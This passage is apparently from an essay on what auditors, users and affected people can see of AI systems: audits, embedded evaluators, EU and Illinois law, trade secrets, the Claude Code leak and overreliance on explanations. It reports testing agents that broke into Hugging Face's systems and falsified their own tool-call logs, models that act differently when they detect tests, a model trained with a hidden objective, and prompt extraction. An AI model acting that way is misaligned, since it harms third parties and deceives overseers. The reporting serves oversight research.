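5. Compare the refusals. If they fall from 47 to 6, the line made most of the difference. If they fall only to 45, the cause is probably elsewhere.

The auditor could also alter activations inside the copy, as researchers do when they test self-reports, or fine-tune the copy to see whether it has abilities it normally doesn't show. Neither changes the original or its logs.

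The auditor's findings are about the copy. To apply them to the original, she needs proof of which version ran, and the copy has to receive the same documents and tool results the original received. A company is also unlikely to let its most valuable weights leave its premises, so the copy will probably run on the company's own machines. The auditor then has to rely on the company, or on some form of attestation, to confirm that it is the right copy.

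### The case for white-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known case for letting auditors do more than query a model and read its outputs. Audits of the leading models at the time relied mainly on this black-box access. The paper argued that white-box access lets auditors calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes it much easier to find inputs that produce harmful behaviour. Auditors can also study the model's internal activity, and fine-tune the model to reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

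Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results. These help an auditor decide what to test. For instance, an auditor who learns that half the training examples about salaries came from one company's files could start by testing the system's answers to salary questions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It argues that they should be the minimum, because they provide concrete evidence about a particular system, are easy to repeat and don't require the auditor to know how the system works. They also avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

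One of its arguments, however, is that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The Volkswagen case is a counterexample, because the cars were designed to behave differently under test. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to. I think this is the strongest reason to give auditors white-box access, though a model that can detect tests may also detect one when an auditor runs a copy of it.

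In 2025, Anthropic tested how access affects an audit. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The training data helped the successful teams a lot, so the experiment supports Casper and colleagues' call for broader access more than it supports access to weights in particular.

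A more recent pilot involved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that outsiders were supposed to inspect or approve the code that ran, but rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts was too much work, so some proprietary code remained that they couldn't inspect. The secure hardware was expected to add less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and from having people review code.

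The debate has since expanded beyond how deeply auditors can look to include when they can look. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer may have used earlier versions internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, and no test of the finished model would reveal that.

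### Six days with OpenAI's records

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received over six days on the premises:

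- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, reconstructed from about 1.2 million entries in a software cache
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with the agents' raw chains of thought
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, to help analyse the data

The auditors couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted after the incident. They also couldn't collect data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, although OpenAI provided further datasets when they asked.

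The completeness of the records mattered at first because OpenAI had selected them. On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search and supplied 1,196. To test the new set's completeness, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor can use this method elsewhere because it compares two records that should agree and doesn't require a statement from the company.

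It was harder to be sure that nobody had altered the records. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But in over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified some of its own tool calls, so the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious. They thought larger-scale tampering by agents was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

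Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but they say they still had to rely substantially on the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them about what happened.

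Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which left out several important ones. They did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain part of the behaviour, but this was also out of scope. Finding out what the agents would have done in other circumstances would have required running the main model again, not just reading more transcripts.

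OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most thirty quotations from the raw chains of thought. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text.

METR and Redwood also took part in a separate pilot that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code and documentation and found several vulnerabilities, but had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

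### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord. It included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

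The question of who would control publication came up almost immediately. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

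Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

Anthropic then gave six METR researchers access much closer to what Amodei had described. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says they received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few types of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.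 METR can then say publicly what type of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, model checkpoints (versions saved during training) and training data. The terms differ widely:

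| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

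Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions for Transluce's staff. Readers who know these conditions can distinguish a problem that an evaluator looked for and didn't find from one it had no means of finding.

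Some of the terms still give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this type of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts these arrangements with METR's view that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

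In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also quotes a condition from Apollo's agreement under which Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Asking for independent evidence makes some sense, since people misremember. But when OpenAI holds most of the records that could provide that evidence, the condition gives the company considerable control over what Apollo can publish.

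Based on the reported terms, Anthropic has nearly fulfilled its pledge with one evaluator. OpenAI has given outsiders much more than black-box access, but not the "employee-like access" that Altman promised.

### What the law lets auditors see

These arrangements are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act gives public authorities some powers, under conditions that differ between two types of technology.

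For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act gives national authorities access to the documentation and the data used to train and test the system. To get the source code, an authority must make a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. These powers will matter mainly once the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply.

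For general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, the power to evaluate belongs to the European Commission and its AI Office. The Office can evaluate a model if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

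The conditions for high-risk systems make examining source code close to a last resort. This protects trade secrets and saves authorities a lot of reading, but it works badly when a system recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Testing a Volkswagen on a fixture would have given an authority no reason to think its tests were insufficient, so it would have needed some other sign of trouble, such as emissions measurements from the road.

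Illinois requires developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor. It is the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some companies to pay for an independent audit every year from January 2028. It applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

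The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the law requires the company to publish. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

The audit concerns whether the company complies with the law, for example by following its own published safety framework. An auditor may be able to judge much of that from documents and interviews. The provision on access doesn't name source code, logs or weights, and it doesn't mention a right to run the model. An auditor who wanted a copy of the model to experiment on would have to argue that they couldn't reasonably do the audit without one.

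## What speaks against opening the code, and who should see what?

An auditor can agree to keep a company's code confidential, but an employee who follows a link to the code from an office agent's explanation usually hasn't agreed to do so. If the link is public, competitors and attackers can follow it too. Companies and governments also object that few people can read code, and that some people use published rules to get around them. Researchers also worry that explanations make people trust wrong answers. Each objection has some merit, but mostly as a reason not to show particular things to particular readers.

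### Most people can't read code

The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that agrees common policy standards. In *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, it recommends giving people plain information about the factors and logic behind an AI system's decision, where feasible and useful, so that they can understand the result and challenge it. But in explaining the principle, the OECD adds that transparency does not in general extend to source code, because code may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome and may be a trade secret.

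The first reason holds for most readers. Claude Code has about 500,000 lines of code. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than two weeks to read it all, and would understand little at that speed. It would be useless to give all of it to an employee who wants to know why an email didn't go out.

A grounded explanation leaves her much less to read, because it points to one rule or one log entry. She can also show the code to a colleague, a union or a lawyer instead of reading it herself. The instruction in Grok's prompt that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism became widely known after only a few users had read the prompt.

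The OECD also warns that a duty to explain can make a system less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a number people can follow. The duty can also burden small companies. These problems come from simplifying a model or writing explanations for it. Showing an existing permission rule to the person it affected doesn't change the system.

### A phone contract for ten euros

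The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a company owes a person affected by an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month.

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The information implied that her credit was very good, but she had been refused based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

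An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had told CK too little. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the company had done enough, so she went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should give her. He said this should include her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, he added a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

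The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A company is not excused from this duty because its system is complicated.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. This is the counterfactual test for the source of a behaviour, applied by changing the person's data.

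The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is clear but false. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the score that led to the refusal, even if CK saw a different one. The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must be full enough for her to verify it. The Court requires the explanation to match the procedure, but doesn't promise her the means to check that it does.

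The judgment supports the OECD's view that code alone is a poor explanation, but it gives no reason to withhold code from someone who also receives a plain account. The right applies only to decisions that a system makes about a person without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An employee whose agent won't attach a spreadsheet probably has no claim under it.

### Secrets that a judge can read

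Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell CK anything more because the rest was a trade secret. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit-scoring formula could easily qualify, since a competitor who learned it could copy it without paying for the research behind it.

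The Court of Justice held that if the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access when it would expose a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with EU law because the interests must be weighed case by case.

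This arrangement is sensible because someone outside the company reads the secret and can compare it with the explanation. But it is slow. The judgment, over a contract worth €10 a month, came more than five years after the 2019 ruling and left the Vienna court to decide what CK would receive. An authority also needs staff who can read a scoring model. Cryptographic proofs could at least confirm that the company applied its secret formula consistently.

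Secrecy also has more commercial value for some parts of an AI system than for others. A developer may have spent a lot of money training the weights. Harnesses are harder to judge, because some companies guard theirs while others publish them. The rule that stops an office agent from emailing attachments to outsiders has no obvious commercial value, so a company that invokes trade secrets to hide it should have to explain why.

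### Promises in trade agreements

Governments have also promised one another not to demand source code. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the newsletter Most Favoured Nation, reproduces a typical clause, Article 207 of the EU-UK trade agreement. Under it, neither side may require access to the source code of software owned by a person or company from the other side. The clause is meant to stop governments from making companies hand over their code as a condition of entering a market.

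The article has several exceptions. Courts, administrative tribunals and competition authorities can still require access, and so can regulators that protect users' safety online, if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. A company can also agree in a contract to share its code, so a government that buys an office agent can make access to the code a condition of the purchase.

Such clauses have already influenced AI law. Most Favoured Nation quotes a Euractiv report on an internal note from April 2021, in which trade officials at the European Commission asked colleagues to remove references in the draft AI Act to "full" access to source code for independent certifiers and public authorities, and to bind both to confidentiality. The Commission made all the changes before it published the draft later that month. These requests may partly explain the tight conditions on which authorities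 can now get the code of high-risk systems.

Negotiators can word the exceptions more or less generously. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) compares India's agreements with the EU and the UK. Both agreements let authorities ask for code during investigations, inspections, enforcement actions and court cases. The UK agreement also has two footnotes that the EU agreement lacks. One recognises "algorithmic accountability" and allows authorities to make companies preserve their code. The other makes clear that the protection doesn't cover descriptions of an algorithm in other forms, such as documentation.

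Kushe argues that India's regulators will see code only after something has gone wrong, whereas the worst risks need checking before release and regularly afterwards. She may be reading the exceptions too narrowly, since an inspection can take place without an accident. Her stronger point is that an authority investigating an incident needs the version that ran and the logs of what it did, and the company may have kept neither.

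Other critics want to change the clauses themselves. A policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government argues that the clauses complicate auditing and recommends that governments remove them or rewrite them to protect trade secrets without blocking AI regulation. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital-rights groups, treats the ban on demanding source code as one of the key problems in the EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore.

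All these clauses restrict governments, so they don't prevent a company from building an agent that links to its own code. But they matter if a legislature wants to require foreign companies to provide such links.

### Rules that people can get around

Suppose the office agent quotes rule 7, which blocks attachments to outside addresses. An employee who wants to leak salaries now knows that she could paste the figures into the body of the email. The company would do better to close this gap than to hide the rule, because she might discover the gap anyway by trying.

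In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the whole system except the key, and security engineers have given similar advice since. For an agent, this means that passwords and access keys stay secret, and that the permission check should work even against someone who has read it. A check that examines everything leaving the company can meet this standard, but a line in the system prompt can't, because the model may disregard it and an attacker who has the exact wording can write a message to get round it. Hiding the prompt is also weak protection, since users have often extracted prompts.

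The advice works less well for rules that rely on indirect signs. If a bank flags transfers above €9,000 and publishes the figure, money launderers will send €8,900. Publishing such a rule can make it useless, because people can change the sign without changing what they are doing.

Publishing a scoring system's code does more damage when people can easily change the traits it scores. France's family benefits fund uses a risk score to decide which claimants to check. In 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of older versions, which it had obtained from the fund. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a claimant's score. Claimants can hardly change these, for example by moving to a rich district, just to lower their score. Publication let the public debate whether the fund should check poor people more often. Releasing old versions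 is a useful compromise when the current one has to stay secret.

People who set a rule sometimes want others to change their behaviour to meet it. If a lender discloses that it looks for two years of bills paid on time, and applicants start to pay on time, the rule has done some good.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks. OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, contained the Heartbleed bug for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. The bug let attackers read passwords and keys from servers' memory. Attackers have the same access to open code as honest readers, and they may be more motivated to search it for mistakes.

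### Half a million lines in a public package

Code that runs on users' own computers is especially hard to keep secret. Claude Code runs this way, so Anthropic has to send each user a copy. It normally sends a bundled version, made by a program that compresses and scrambles the source files so that people can hardly read them.

On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, a file that maps the bundled code back to the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that within hours people had copied the complete source to several GitHub repositories. Anthropic removed the package, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article on the leak, people had already made more than 40,000 copies. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026)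 notes that this was the second such exposure in about a year.

Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak exposed the harness but not any model weights. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and said it involved no customer data or credentials. Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who reviewed the leak for Nolan, worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards. Nolan adds that competitors could study the code to improve their own products. Both predictions are plausible, but they were made on the day of the leak and are not evidence of how much harm it did.

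The episode weakens the security case for keeping this kind of code closed. If a harness would be unsafe once attackers had read it, a single packaging mistake was already enough to make it unsafe. Even without the mistake, attackers could have worked through the bundled version, much as researchers did with Volkswagen's firmware. Companies can keep secrets much more reliably in code that stays on their own servers.

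A leak is also a poor substitute for publication. Competitors and attackers can learn a lot from one old copy, but nobody can use it to confirm an explanation from a later version, and Claude Code has changed many times since. The one small exception is a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. The leaked version, 2.1.88, came out a few days after the update that introduced the bug, so it probably contained it. A user who wondered why Claude had become so forgetful could, in principle, have looked for the cause in the leaked code.

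### Explanations that people trust too much

A link to a file can make an answer look reliable even if the file doesn't support it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how explanations affect trust, mostly with systems simpler than agents.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing what happens when people see the workings. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone received equally good predictions, but only some participants saw how the model calculated them. Across experiments with 3,800 participants, those who saw the workings of the simpler, two-fact model were better at predicting what it would do. However, people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it had made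 a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded these participants.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. People judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the assistant than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong.

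Greater acceptance isn't always bad. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and explanations raise the share of answers people accept from 70% to 80%, whether the answers are right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, people will accept eight more right ones and two more wrong ones. That may be worthwhile for restaurant tips but far too risky for deleting databases. Greater acceptance also doesn't help people identify the wrong answers, and helping them do that is the purpose of a grounded explanation.

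Language models can be more persuasive because they write fluent reasons for any conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, giving some a model's explanation and others passages from a search engine. The people with explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than those who had only the passages.

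Links have a similar effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who opened the citations reported less trust, but people chose whether to open them, so some may have done so because they were already suspicious. The result for random citations is stronger evidence, and it suggests that file names in an agent's answers could raise trust even when the files don't support those answers.

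The best reply comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five studies, they asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often people accepted the AI's wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. When the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy, people accepted fewer wrong answers than without an explanation.

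None of these experiments used links to a system's own code, but their results suggest how to design such links. A link should open at the exact line and show the value in effect during the run, with the log entry beside it. The harness could also block citations to files the model hadn't opened, which would at least remove random citations.

### What France requires of its public bodies

France has tried to serve several kinds of reader at once. Its Law for a Digital Republic, passed in October 2016, created duties for public bodies that use algorithms. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, explains that these duties apply whenever an administration uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision, even if the algorithm processes no personal data.

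The administration has to tell people that it used an algorithm. If someone asks, it has to explain intelligibly how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, how it weighted them in that person's case, and what operations it performed. The EU's Court of Justice later required a similar explanation for CK.

The law also serves readers with more time or expertise. Etalab's *Fiche pratique : l'inventaire des principaux traitements algorithmiques*, a government guide, describes the duty to list the main algorithms behind individual decisions and their rules. The law firm CMS's *Logiciel libre* explains that the 2016 law brought source code under the rules on access to administrative documents, so people can request it. Exceptions include one for the security of computer systems.

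Parcoursup, the platform that allocates places in higher education, shows how the duties work in a disputed case. It went live in 2018 amid protests about selection and secrecy. The day before the first offers went out, the higher education ministry published the code of the platform's algorithms so that anyone could check how the platform worked.

At a parliamentary hearing in March 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), the deputy Philippe Latombe said that the administration had refused to publish Parcoursup's algorithm and that a court had accepted the refusal because of security flaws. The commission that handles disputes over access to documents had favoured publication. Latombe probably meant parts of the platform that the ministry had not released in 2018. A partial release can be enough for people who want to see how the matching works, but it doesn't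 let them check the rest.

The witness at that hearing was Soizic Pénicaud, a co-founder of the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, a volunteer group that monitors public algorithms. She contrasted the French refusals with practice in Britain, where, she said, the British have concluded that it is better to patch a vulnerable algorithm than to refuse to publish it. That is sound advice if the flaw is in the code and someone has the budget to repair it, but it doesn't help when the code is fine and the risk is that people will game the rule.

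Compliance has been poor. ENA's *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2020), a report from the school that then trained France's senior civil servants, found that administrations were adopting the rules gradually and unevenly. *Réaliser l'inventaire des algorithmes publics*, a later French government commitment to help ministries complete their lists, acknowledged that users and even the administrations had only a partial view of which systems were in use. Pénicaud testified in 2026 that transparency still had large gaps. Seventy volunteers had helped compile the 2025 edition of her group's own inventory, although the law makes administrations responsible for listing their algorithms.

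Pénicaud also pointed out that an administration faces no penalty if it ignores the rules. The public puts little pressure on it either. The Défenseur des droits receives few complaints about algorithms, because people usually contest the result of a decision and can't see that a program helped to produce it. The low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that administrations comply. France combines a plain explanation for the person affected, a public list and code on request. This is a good combination in principle, but it needs a regulator that can punish refusals and test whether the published rules are the ones in use.

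### Who should see what

An agent's behaviour often affects someone other than the person asking it questions. CK never used the credit-scoring system that assessed her. In the office, the employee uses the agent, but the people whose salaries are in the spreadsheet would be harmed if the agent sent it to the wrong address. The employee needs to see the rule that stopped her, while the people on the payroll mostly need to know what the agent may do with their data, and they shouldn't have to learn to use the agent to find out.

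The agent needs access to its own records to answer either of them, but a language model may repeat anything in its input to someone who asks cleverly enough. The harness should limit what the agent can read to what the person asking is allowed to see. If the employee may read rule 7 but not the logs of her colleagues' requests, the agent shouldn't be able to open those logs while it answers her. The agent also doesn't need passwords or permission to change the files it cites.

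The table applies to a company that keeps its code private. With an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, every reader can see the source, and only the logs, local settings and passwords need protection.

| Reader | What they could read | Why | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The rule, setting or prompt line behind an answer, in the version that ran, and the log of their own session | To check the answer and correct their own settings | They trust the link without opening it, or use the rule to get around it |
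| Affected person | A plain account of the procedure applied to them, their data, and what would have changed the result; more if a court or authority allows it | To understand the decision and contest it | The account is clear but false, and they can't check it |
| Developer | Code, prompts, settings, weights and training records; users' logs only when a repair requires them | To find the source of a behaviour and change it | They expose private data, or show outsiders only the records that suit them |
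| Auditor | Code, settings and logs, read-only, and a separate copy of the system to run and alter | To test the company's account independently | Secrets leak, or the company chooses what the auditor sees |
| The system itself | Documentation, settings and source for the running version, read-only, and only the logs that the person asking may see | To answer from records instead of guessing | It reveals secrets to a clever questioner, or cites a record that had nothing to do with the behaviour |
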